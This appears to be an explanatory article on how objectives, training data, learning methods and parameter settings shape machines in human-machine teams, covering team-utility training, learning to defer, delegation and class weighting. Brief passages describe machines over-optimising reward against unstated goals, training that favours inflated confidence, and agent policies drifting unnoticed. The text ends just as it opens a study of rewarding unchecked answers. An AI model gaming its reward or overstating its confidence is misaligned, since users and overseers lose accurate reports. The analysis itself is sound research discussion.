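# How objectives, training data, learning methods and parameters shape a machine's behaviour in a team with people

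## The four design choices and the team they act in

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines whose actions jointly determine a result. The machine can be a robot, an alarm, a program that gives advice or a software assistant. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "machine" for everything from fixed if-then rules to large models that learn from data. Four choices that people make before the machine joins the team do much to determine how it behaves: the quantity that training maximises, the material the machine learns from, the learning method, and the settings of its adjustable parameters.

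Interdependence separates a teammate from a tool. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a National Academies chapter on military teams, makes this distinction, noting that a soldier may rely heavily on a map or a helmet without forming a team with it. The chapter also reports an objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks the word "teammate" may mislead users about what a machine can do and prefers terms such as "supertool". The chapter keeps the word but adds that it does not make person and machine equals in ability, responsibility or authority. The objection does not affect the definition above, which requires only that both sides affect the result.

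Such teams take several forms. In the *adviser and decider* form, which researchers study most, a machine recommends and a person decides. Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 papers in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) and placed 18 of their 54 experiments in this form. In one, a model labels a photograph and the person considers the label before giving the final answer. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) points out that developers usually train such an adviser for its own accuracy, although the pair's decision is the one that matters.

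*Two players acting at once* share a task in real time, as in the video game Rocket League, where person and machine each drive a car and either can take the ball. With an *assistant and user*, the user hands over a whole task, such as booking a flight, and the machine carries it out. With a *monitor and alarm*, the machine watches and calls the person when needed. The basic alarm in *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) goes off as soon as the estimated probability of a bad outcome exceeds a set threshold. According to *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022), designers typically set that threshold low because a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm.

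Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over freely from one type of team to another. One reason for caution is that a person can reject bad advice before it does any harm, but a co-player's bad move takes effect before the person can reject it.

### From choices to conduct

A machine's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. The *intended goal* is what the human teammates want from the joint work, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *mismatch* is a difference between what the machine does and what its human teammates intend. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes a common form, in which a machine may "over-optimize for task reward at the expense of user preferences". Teammates can also want different things, so a machine may do what one person intends but not what another does. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) acknowledges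 that the meaning of "goal alignment" in a team is unclear, and accepts that members may hold separate goals as long as these do not conflict.

The *objective* is the quantity the machine is trained to maximise (a reward) or minimise (a loss). *Training data* is everything the machine learns from, including recorded examples, labels, ratings and the partners it practises with. The *learning method* is the procedure that turns an objective and data into behaviour. A *parameter* is a number or option that people set, such as a threshold, a weight or a default.

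Engineers also use "parameters" for the numbers inside a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers, often billions of them, and nobody picks them by hand, so *learned weights* is the clearer name. The two senses are easy to confuse. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of general-purpose models to give the "number of parameters", which means learned weights. A few lines later it requires "the relevance of the different parameters", which reads more naturally as settings.

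Three terms for ways of training recur throughout the field:

- *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial. The machine acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. It needs a score but no example of good behaviour, so it can arrive at strategies that no person would have demonstrated.
- *Imitation* works from recordings. Training adjusts the learned weights until the machine's choices match what a person did in the same situation, faults included.
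- *Self-play* supplies the partners for reinforcement learning by having the machine practise with copies of itself. It spares people from sitting through millions of rounds, but every partner shares the machine's own habits.

The four choices fit together in one line. A method, run with given parameters on given data, searches for a policy that scores well on the objective:

policy = method(objective, data, parameters)

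The intended goal does not appear on the right-hand side, so it affects the policy only to the extent that one of the four design choices includes it, perhaps as a term in the reward, a habit visible in the recordings, or a limit that someone sets by hand. Some parameters also affect behaviour after training. For instance, adjusting an alarm's threshold changes when the alarm fires without changing the learned weights.

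In the herding game in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), each of 62 students worked with a machine partner to drive three to five virtual cattle into a pen as quickly as possible. Some of the machine partners had been trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −0.0001 per time step, +0.6/N for containing an animal and −1.2/N for an escape, where N is the number of animals. With three animals, containing one earned 0.2, equal to the penalty for 2,000 time steps, and an escape lost 0.4. The reward had no term for whether the person could predict which animal the machine would go for next.

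The researchers trained two versions with the same network, method, reward and number of training steps. One version practised with copies of itself, and the other with a program that follows rules derived from human players. The second version's paths were more like those of earlier human pairs, scoring 0.049 higher on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. With five animals, its choice of targets was also closer to the human pattern, by 0.031, but with three or four animals the two versions' choices did not differ reliably. These differences are small, and resemblance to other human pairs is only an indirect measure of what a given teammate wants. Since those training settings were the same, though, the practice partner is the likely cause of the differences.

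### A packing robot, changed one choice at a time

An invented example helps distinguish the four choices. A robot arm and a person pack boxes at the same bench. The robot fills a small box in 20 seconds and a large one in 60. The person wants every customer's order to be complete when the van leaves, and does not want to be rushed or struck.

Suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning and gives the robot one point per packed box. Small boxes then earn three points a minute and large ones earn one, so training favours a policy that takes the small boxes and leaves the large ones to the person. If the developer raises the reward for a large box to four points, large boxes earn four points a minute while small ones still earn three. The robot now takes the large boxes first, and the small ones pile up. Each policy scores well on its own reward, but neither reward includes a term for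 complete orders.

The practice partner also affects what the robot learns, even if the reward stays at one point per box. Training with copies of itself, the robot learns to slide each box across the bench the moment it is full, because a copy always has its gripper in place. When a person has turned away to fetch tape, the box falls on the floor. The developer could instead use a *human model*, a program that imitates human behaviour and stands in for a person during training. If the model pauses and turns away as real packers do, some boxes fall in training and earn nothing, so a policy that waits earns more points.

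The developer might also have the robot imitate recordings of two experienced packers instead of learning by trial and error. The robot then takes boxes in the same sequence as the packers. If they worked order by order, the robot does too, so it learns part of the intended goal without anyone writing it down. It also learns to overfill boxes when a van is due if the packers did that. This change alters more than the learning method, because the objective is now to match the recordings closely and the recordings are new data. The four choices can be defined separately, but in practice changing one often changes another.

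The robot's minimum distance from the person is a parameter that can be changed without altering the learned weights. At 1 metre, the robot stops whenever the packer leans in. If that happens 40 times an hour and each stop lasts 15 seconds, the robot stands still for ten minutes of every hour. At 0.3 metres, it might stop only four times an hour, for a total of one minute, but its arm would swing close past the packer's shoulder.

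### Who makes each choice, and who can see it

The developer usually picks the objective, the learning method and most of the training data. The organisation that deploys the machine may add data from its own records and often sets parameters such as the robot's minimum distance. Users choose among the options left to them, sometimes supply ratings, and decide what to hand over to the machine.

Users' decisions about which tasks to give a machine can feed back into its design. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) gives the example of an agent that books flights. Users never give it business trips, because the right booking depends heavily on their employer's travel guidelines and their own itinerary. The developer then serves users best by removing business travel from the training data and optimising the agent for personal trips, even if this makes it worse at booking business trips.

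The people who work beside a machine can seldom see these design choices. Companies often keep code, model structure and training data secret, as Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) observe in *Machine behaviour*, an early statement of the view that people shape a machine's conduct by choosing its algorithm, feedback and data. In many settings, outsiders can observe only inputs and outputs. Even with the source code, they may be unable to predict what a machine will do. In the herding experiment, the researchers did not tell participants which policy controlled their partner, and most people who meet a machine at work are probably in a similar position.

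The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to record some of these choices. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include the key design choices and "what the system is designed to optimise for". But providers write that documentation mainly for regulators, and a packer at the bench would not normally read it.

### What the four choices leave out

Besides these four choices, a machine built on a language model also acts on its instructions, including the system prompt, a standing text that a developer or employer places ahead of the user's requests. It may also draw on a memory of earlier sessions. The interface matters even when the policy stays the same. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) summarises field studies of security centres, where analysts sort automated alerts. According to those studies, the analysts' behaviour depends on how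 alerts and confidence signals are presented as well as on the model's accuracy.

People's beliefs about their partner also affect how much they cooperate. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Bots were better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage vanished once the players learned that their partner was a bot.

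A team's accuracy also depends on factors outside the machine, such as how its people are paid. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared incentive schemes for people who made decisions with AI advice. Where people were better judges than the AI, team accuracy ranged from 48% to 57% depending on the scheme. Where the AI was better, accuracy ranged from 81% to 87%. The schemes made almost no difference where the two were equally good.

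People also adapt to the machine, and not always to the team's benefit. The National Academies describe a study of three-member crews controlling a remotely piloted aircraft, in which a synthetic teammate could exchange messages but did not anticipate what information the others needed. The human members had to ask for it, which delayed the work. They then adopted the machine's habits, and coordination broke down across the crew. In the herding game, too, people's choice of targets varied with their partner when there were five animals, though their paths did not. bin Kamruddin and colleagues speculate that some participants deferred to a partner they saw as capable. Knowing all four design choices therefore helps more in predicting the machine's policy than in predicting the team's result.

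Agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, pose a more basic challenge. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that their objectives and behaviour may keep shifting during use. Updates alter what the agent can do, system prompts and safety policies change, access to tools expands, and memory changes what the agent retrieves and prioritises. An agent may therefore follow a different policy from one session to the next, sometimes without its users knowing. The AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for such changes. As worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* page, a system has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

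Lou and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how far or how often agents drift. Updates fit the four-part account easily, because a developer who updates a machine makes some of the four choices again. Rahwan and colleagues had already noted that a software update can spread one change in a driverless car's behaviour to millions of cars at once. Memory and prompts are harder to fit in, because they can change what the machine does without changing its learned weights, as when the packing robot stores a note that this packer likes heavy items at the bottom.

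In this dispute, "objective" can also mean either the quantity that training maximised, which is already fixed, or the priorities that an agent works out for a particular task, which can change within the hour. Design choices influence how a machine responds to a new prompt or memory but do not determine which ones it will receive, so a test describes the machine as it was on the day of the test.

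## Choosing an objective that scores the team's result

Developers usually train an adviser for its own accuracy, which suits a machine that works alone. But when a person makes the final decision, the machine's accuracy matters only in the cases where the person follows its advice. The person's effort also matters, because working through a case takes time. A machine can therefore become more accurate without helping its team, and a less accurate one may help more.

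### When a rational person accepts advice

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built a small mathematical model of this situation. For each case, the machine recommends an answer and reports its confidence, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The person either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision adds 1 to the team's score and an error subtracts β. Solving a case takes the person effort, which subtracts a further k (λ in the paper), and the person is right with the same probability a on every case.

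The model assumes that the person takes the reported confidence at face value and picks the option with the higher expected payoff. If the confidence is p, accepting earns on average

p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

and solving earns

a − (1 − a)β − k = (1 + β)a − β − k.

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

p ≥ a − k/(1 + β).

This cut-off is below a whenever effort carries any penalty, so a rational person will sometimes accept advice that is less reliable than their own work because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort. As the penalty for errors grows, the cut-off rises towards a.

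If a person is always right (a = 1), with k = 0.5 and β = 1, the cut-off is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75 and solving a case always earns 0.50. An adviser that reports a confidence of 0.74 on every case, and is right 74% of the time, never reaches the cut-off. The person therefore solves every case, and the team earns 0.50 per case, the same as with no machine. A second adviser reports a confidence of 0.95 on half the cases and 0.50 on the rest, so it is right 72.5% of the time. The person accepts its advice on the confident half, earning 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 per case, and solves the other half for 0.50 per case. The team then earns 0.70 per case on average, even though the second adviser is less accurate than the first.

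Developers seldom train on accuracy directly. They usually minimise log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine gave to the correct answer. Log-loss rewards well-founded confidence, so in this example it would also favour the 72.5% adviser (0.45 against 0.57, where lower is better). But it also rewards improvements that the team cannot use. If the machine's confidence on some cases rises from 0.55 to 0.70, and its accuracy rises with it, log-loss falls, but the person still solves those cases themselves and the team's score on them stays at 0.50. A model too simple to do well everywhere may achieve that improvement by making more errors on cases where the person would have accepted its advice.

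### Training on the team's payoff

Bansal and colleagues turned the team's expected payoff into a training objective and compared it with log-loss. They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each of two synthetic datasets and four real ones, which covered credit lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They mostly used the values of a, k and β given above, and used the model's rational decision-maker in place of human participants.

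Expected team utility rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, while the machine's own accuracy fell in eleven. The largest rise came from the linear model on Scenario1, a synthetic dataset that the researchers designed to illustrate the problem. Accuracy dropped from 85.8% to 69.3%, and expected utility rose by 0.102, from 0.524 to 0.626. (The paper's text gives the new value as 0.606, but three of its tables agree on the 0.102 gain.) The retrained model made more high-confidence predictions and was less accurate on cases that the person would solve anyway, as the researchers had hoped.

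When they instead calculated utility from actual outcomes, with 1 for each correct decision, −1 for each error and a deduction for effort, it fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. On the hospital data, the linear model's actual utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765 even though its expected utility had risen by 0.066. Scenario1 was one of the exceptions, with a rise from 0.593 to 0.654.

Confidence affects the two measures differently. For an accepted case, the expected utility is (1 + β)q − β, where q is the probability that the machine gave to the correct answer. With β = 1, a correct recommendation has an expected utility of 0.60 at a confidence of 0.80 and 0.90 at a confidence of 0.95, but its actual utility is 1 in both cases. Training can therefore raise expected utility by making the machine more confident, even if the number of correct decisions stays the same.

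Expected utility does not seem to encourage calibrated confidence under the formula Bansal and colleagues use, although they write that it does. A calibrated machine is right on 80% of the cases where it reports 0.80. If the person accepts its answers on those cases, actual outcomes average 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which beats the 0.50 from solving. The training score, however, is 0.60 on the 80% that are correct and −0.60 on the rest, which averages only 0.36 because the machine's uncertainty is counted twice. A calibrated machine has to be right about 85% of the time before this score passes 0.50, although the team benefits from 75% upwards. Training on this score therefore encourages either inflated confidence or pushing useful cases below the cut-off.

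Something like this seems to have happened on the credit-risk data. The linear model trained with log-loss had an expected utility of 0.487, slightly below the 0.50 that the person would score alone. Retraining produced a model that was always uncertain, so the person solved every case. Bansal and colleagues treat this as a reason to ask whether such tasks should have an AI adviser. By actual outcomes, though, the team scored 0.575 with the original adviser and 0.500 with the retrained one.

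A weak search procedure could also have produced the mismatch. To check, the researchers reduced each dataset to two features and searched the possible linear models exhaustively. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but outcome utility fell on five. When they searched directly for the best outcome utility, they found models that the training objective had missed, and these improved on log-loss for four of the six datasets.

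The objective also made the models hard to train. Gradient-based training adjusts a model's weights in whichever direction improves the objective. Below the cut-off, the team earns the same amount whatever the machine predicts, so a small adjustment changes nothing and the gradient is zero. Untrained models are uncertain about nearly every case, so training failed to improve them. The researchers got round this by starting from a model they had already trained with log-loss, although cases below the cut-off still contribute nothing to the gradient.

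The benefit also depended on how accurate the person was. On the credit-risk data, the gain in expected utility was 0.013 with a perfect decision-maker and 0.133 with one who was right 80% of the time. Raising β from 1 to 5 moved the cut-off from 0.75 to about 0.92, and the gain on the hospital data disappeared. These gains are all in expected utility, so the doubts about that measure apply here too.

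### Whether people behave as the model assumes

The 180 participants in *When Thinking Pays Off* faced the same choice between accepting and solving. They had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs, and saw the AI's label and a confidence band for each one. Under ordinary pay, they accepted the advice 50.5% of the time. The rate was 73.4% on images where the AI was better than people and 22.1% where people were better. Participants clearly responded to how reliable the advice was, but there was no sharp cut-off, since they still turned down about a quarter of the advice on images where the AI was better. Differences in skill and patience between participants could explain some of that.

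The same study gives reason to doubt that effort belongs in the objective. Under Bansal and colleagues' measure, even a person who would be right every time scores better by accepting advice that is 80% reliable. An employer who counts only correct decisions would call that overreliance. The study's researchers tried to correct it by paying for independent work. A bonus for each correct answer when participants chose to solve the problem themselves cut acceptance to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. Participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve and then submitting the AI's answer. A bonus that applied only where the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy slightly, to 65.3%.

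Calibration is the other assumption, and it is not enough. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested it with 703 people and a card game. Each round used a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of them, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, stated their confidence, and could revise both after seeing the AI's confidence. The AI was perfectly calibrated by construction. The sample of cards on view varied between groups. In one group, the sample showed too few red cards whenever the pile held more red than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when it held fewer. The participants' own impressions were therefore misleading in the rounds where they could have corrected the AI.

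Participants in the better-aligned groups recovered from a poor first guess at least 15 percentage points more often, although the AI was equally well calibrated for everyone. The researchers then used earlier players' stated confidence to adjust the AI's confidence for the badly aligned group, and gained about two points. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), the same pair had already proved that for some data a rational person can never decide optimally from calibrated confidence alone. Alignment with the person's own confidence removes that obstacle. It may also help people learn when to trust the machine. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a learner can find the best decision rule more efficiently under perfect alignment.

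Other user studies had similar results. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe one in which people tended to do better when the AI's confidence was skewed than when it was calibrated. In another, confidence scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated. A developer who wants to train on the team's result therefore needs data about the people as well as the task, including how sure people are and how often they are right when they are sure.

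### Training a machine to hand cases over

The machine can also decide who handles each case, an approach called *learning to defer*. Its objective counts one error whenever the party that handled the case got it wrong:

loss = (1 − r) × [machine wrong] + r × [person wrong]

Here r is 1 if the machine hands the case over and 0 if the machine keeps it, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true. The best rule is to hand over a case when the person's chance of being right on it is at least as high as the machine's. If the person is right 85% of the time on one kind of scan, the machine should keep the scans where its confidence is 90% and hand over those where it is 70%.

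Gradient training cannot use this loss directly, because r jumps between 0 and 1. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard substitute, which Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020. This substitute treats "defer" as an extra label. Training raises the score of the correct label on every case, and also raises the score of "defer" on cases the human expert got right. The machine hands a case to the expert when "defer" has the highest score. Developers therefore need a record of the expert's answers on the training cases.

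Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained the predictor together with the rule for when to ask the person, and added a penalty for each question. During training, the team's answer is a weighted blend of the person's and the machine's. Where the person's answer has nearly all the weight, the machine's errors hardly affect the loss, so training concentrates on the other cases. The researchers compared this with the usual approach of training the predictor alone and adding the asking rule afterwards.

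On a task of classifying galaxies, joint training reduced the total loss by an average of 39% for one-layer models and about 9% for two-layer ones. On a task of finding breast cancer that had spread, using slides of lymph nodes, the average reductions were under 6%, and close to zero for some of the larger models. A model with little capacity can't do well on every case, so it benefits most from training that focuses it on the cases the person won't cover. The benefit on the slides was larger when a missed cancer was penalized more heavily than a false alarm.

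Joint training also redistributed the model's errors on the cancer slides. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group of 10% of the slides. The separately trained model had an error rate of 29% on that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors there but made more on a group where the pathologists were almost perfect. Joint training reduced the overall loss by only 2%, and only 127 slides in the dataset had pathologists' answers. The researchers used recorded answers throughout, so the results do not show how pathologists would respond to a machine that sends them only selected cases.

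Real experts' accuracy also varies over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists cleared about 83% of healthy patients at the start of the morning but only about 72% towards noon. A machine trained on their average accuracy would send them too many cases late in the morning. Mou and colleagues propose a method that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and defers less as accuracy drops. It outperformed the standard method on three tasks with simulated experts. One practical weakness is that the machine can track the expert's accuracy only through cases it has handed over, and only after someone has verified the answers.

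A harder limit comes from information the machine lacks. Suppose its confidence is 0.80 on a group of patients. The doctor is right 95% of the time for the half whose history she knows well and 45% for the others, an average of 70%. The machine has only the average, so it keeps every case and the team is right 80% of the time. Perfect routing would give her the patients she knows well and reach 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that no amount of training closes this kind of gap while the deciding information stays hidden from the machine. This is a problem because private knowledge is often the reason for keeping a person in the team. They also point out that a routing system that could predict exactly when the person is right might make the person unnecessary.

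### Designing a machine to which people delegate

A user decides whether to hand a task to a delegate, such as a shopping or booking agent, before seeing what it would do. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* gives a worked example of how this changes the objective. The correct action is a number, such as the highest price worth paying for an item. The user can tell which row of the table below a task belongs to, and the machine can tell which column. All sixteen combinations are equally likely, and the error is the squared distance from the correct number.

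| What the user sees | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | User's error | Machine trained on all rows | Machine trained without row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |

A user working alone does best by choosing the average of the row, which is perfect in row 3 and poor elsewhere. A machine trained on all four rows chooses the average of each column, and row 3 distorts those averages. The user would never delegate row 3, so the developer can leave it out of the training data. The user still delegates the other three rows, and the team's average error falls from 54.5 to 5.3. If each machine is judged alone on all four rows, the retrained machine has an average error of about 268, compared with 202 for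 the original.

Training a machine for the tasks people will delegate to it is difficult because those tasks depend on how it performs, which depends on the tasks it was trained for. A developer could release a general agent, see where people use it, retrain it for those uses and repeat. Each round improves the team's result or leaves it unchanged, but the process can settle on a design far from the best one. In simulations with simple linear tasks, this process came close to the best design as the number of features grew. Finding the best design directly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

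A company may also be tempted to maximize usage, but in some settings a machine designed to maximize delegation leaves the team far worse off than the best delegate would. All of these results assume that users know how well the machine performs on each type of task and delegate whenever it does better on average than they do. Someone who likes to stay in control or distrusts algorithms would delegate less.

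### Combining agreement with correction

A person may also stop listening to an adviser that concentrates on their weak spots. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* models this by assuming that people keep their own answer when they are confident and, when they are unsure, follow the machine with a probability equal to its rate of agreement with them on the confident cases. If the machine contradicts a person on 40% of the cases where they feel sure, they take its advice on only 60% of the others. Training for correct answers on the hard cases can therefore reduce the trust people need to follow the machine's advice in those cases.

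Amin, Yin and Khanna propose training two models. One imitates the person's answers on cases where the person is confident, and the other learns the correct answers on cases where the person is unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it does not need to measure the person's confidence at the time.

They tested the idea on photographs of dog breeds and everyday objects:

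| Adviser | Accuracy of the adviser alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| None (person alone) | – | 65.1% |
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model that imitates the person | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model for the person's weak spots | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Combination of two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The combination raised team accuracy by 6.0 percentage points over the standard model and by 4.2 over the single model trained for the team. The paper's headline figures of 9% and 6% are relative gains. But the researchers simulated the team's decisions, using their own model of trust and human error patterns estimated from a pilot study. They also stopped training each model at roughly human accuracy, to leave room for the person to contribute. The combined system was still more accurate alone than with the simulated person, so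 using it alone would have given the best result on this task.

The design also has a drawback that the simulation does not capture. When a person is confident and wrong, the imitating model tends to agree. This does no harm in the simulation, because a confident person ignores the machine anyway. But a real radiologist who felt sure of a diagnosis might look again if the machine disagreed.

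## Setting the price of each kind of error

The objectives in the previous section mostly penalized every wrong answer equally, but people rarely mind all errors equally. A false alarm for pneumonia leads to another test, while a missed case can be fatal. Experiments with X-ray classifiers and code reviewers showed that training a machine with numerical penalties that reflect this difference can make it serve the stated priorities worse.

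### Two ways to use the same price

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, take as their leading example a hospital that regards one missed pneumonia as equal to 99 false alarms. Suppose a machine estimates that a patient has pneumonia with probability q. Flagging a healthy patient costs 1, so flagging costs 1 − q on average. Passing over a sick patient costs 99, so staying silent costs 99q on average. Flagging is at least as good when

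99q ≥ 1 − q, which means q ≥ 1/100 = 0.01.

The developer can apply this price after training. The machine then learns with ordinary log-loss, and the hospital flags every patient above 0.01. Alternatively, the developer can multiply the loss on every pneumonia image by 99 during training. Engineers call this multiplier a class weight. A machine trained this way no longer does best by reporting q. Its loss is lowest when it reports

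99q / (99q + 1 − q),

which equals 0.5 when q is 0.01. Flagging every report above 0.5 therefore leads to the same decisions as flagging every q above 0.01, provided both machines have learned equally well from the X-rays.

Developers often expect the weighted machine to learn better, because the error weights are applied during training and can influence what it learns. Autor and colleagues called this the "aligned learning premise" and tested it on two kinds of images.

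### X-rays, cats and maple trees

The medical test used a 121-layer network and 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding. The network chose among all the diseases at once, so the rule the researchers applied after training differed slightly from a cut-off of 0.01. They multiplied the pneumonia probability by 99, then picked the class with the largest value. They repeated the test with three other diseases in place of pneumonia, and once with weights that compensate for how rare each disease is.

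For the other test, they fine-tuned a network with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. The 99-fold penalty applied to the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They ran every version five times and scaled the loss weights so that both methods started from the same expected loss.

| Class with the higher price | Weighted loss, price used in training | Weighted loss, price applied afterwards | Gain in the value of decisions |
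|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 5.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 2.3% |
| All diseases, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 4.0% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.9% |

Weighted training minimises weighted loss, yet the networks trained without class weights had a lower average weighted loss in all seven settings. In every setting except infiltration, their worst run beat the best run of the networks trained with class weights. The last column shows a score in which each correct classification counts by the weight of its class. The gains on this score are smaller, and two are zero, because a better probability changes a decision only if it moves the case across a cut-off.

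Developers still have to weight each kind of error, either during training or in a later adjustment. For pneumonia, on measures that weighted the errors, networks trained without the weights and not adjusted afterwards did worse than networks trained with them.

Two details make the result less striking for a hospital. For each run, the researchers reported the best score on the test images at any point in training, which inflates both methods' scores. In earlier work on a yes-or-no pneumonia classifier, three of the same researchers found an effect in the same direction, but it was too small to matter much economically. They suspect the problem grows with the number of classes.

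### Why the weight helps choosing but weakens learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing classification into two tasks. *Learning* means telling cases apart, so that sick patients get high probabilities and healthy ones low probabilities. *Choosing* means turning a probability into a report. The formula above shows that the weight makes the machine choose correctly, but its effect on learning is a problem.

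Suppose half the patients in a group have pneumonia, and the machine, unable to distinguish them, gives each a probability of 0.5. A pattern in the X-rays would split them into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Under ordinary log-loss, learning this pattern lowers the average loss by 0.368, from 0.693 to 0.325.

If pneumonia has a weight of 1.98 and its absence a weight of 0.02, the ratio stays at 99 to 1 and the average weight stays at 1. With these weights, the machine already reports 0.99 for the whole group before it learns the pattern. Afterwards it reports 0.999 for one half and 0.92 for the other. Its reports hardly change, and the loss falls only from 0.056 to 0.039. This drop of 0.017 is less than a twentieth of the drop without the weights.

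Gradient-based training changes a network in proportion to how much the change lowers the loss, so it does little to teach the weighted network the pattern. Scaling up all the weights would not fix this, because developers would have to compensate with smaller training steps.

At very low probabilities, the comparison reverses. Splitting a group at 0.01 into halves at 0.001 and 0.019 lowers the ordinary loss by 0.0050 and the weighted loss by 0.0057. The weight thus shifts learning towards cases near the cut-off. This would suit the hospital, which flags patients at 0.1 and 0.9 alike, if a network could learn about borderline patients in isolation, but it probably cannot. The visual features that separate clear cases are likely to help with unclear ones too, so a network that learns less from clear cases may also do worse near the cut-off. The theory shows that the incentive to learn is weaker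 over most of the range, but not that the trained network must be worse.

Noise may also contribute. Only about 0.3% of the training images, roughly 190, showed pneumonia. Weighting them 99 times as heavily as the rest gives them over a fifth of the total weight, so chance details of those few images can sway the whole network. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise, but reject it because unadjusted probabilities should then do better too. This argument seems weak, because unadjusted probabilities score badly on a weighted measure however much the network has learned. The practical advice is the same under either explanation.

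### When a price in training helps

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the developer can weight the errors during training or account for them afterwards when choosing the cut-off, with the same result. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) show in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* that, in this limit, the probability from a weighted model always rises with the probability from an unweighted one. The two models therefore rank cases in the same order and need only different cut-offs.

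Weights can help when a model is too simple to fit all the data. If a decision tree is limited to a few questions about each case, the choice of questions matters, and weights change that choice. Sakho and colleagues found artificial datasets on which such trees did better with weights, particularly when the rare class was concentrated in one isolated region. This is consistent with Wilder and colleagues' results for small models.

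Weighting some errors more heavily than others may have no lasting effect in large networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested ratios of up to 256 to 1 and found a strong effect early in training, which mostly disappeared as training continued long enough. A network that can fit every training example can avoid errors on one class without making more errors on another.

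Class weights do work in the middle case of retraining only the last layer of a large network. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) uses a simplified model of the data to derive the weight that equalises the error rates of a rare and a common class. If the rare class makes up 20% of the examples, the usual rule gives it a weight of 4, but the derived weight is 7 when there are only five examples for each input to the last layer. With fewer than 2.5 examples per input, no weight equalises the two error rates.

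The penalty for an error can also vary from one example to the next. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) set higher penalties for errors on clear-cut cases, such as comments that all annotators had called toxic. Using these penalties in training reduced the penalty-weighted error by 14.5% on photographs of injured turkeys, but raised it by 6.6% on photographs of plants. It made almost no difference on toxic comments or blood pressure. On the plant photographs, the penalties did reduce the error when the researchers trained the whole network instead of only a classifier on top of it. They tentatively suggest that training with such penalties helps when the machine can predict them from its inputs.

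A developer can find out which method works better for a particular task by training one model with the price built in, training another and applying the price afterwards, and comparing their errors weighted by price. If the two do equally well, applying the price afterwards is more convenient, because a hospital that lowers its price from 99 to 49 only has to move the cut-off to 0.02 instead of retraining the model.

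### Paying a code reviewer

In reinforcement learning, developers set a reward for each kind of answer. Some answers are much easier to check than others. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when developers reward a kind of answer that nobody checks.

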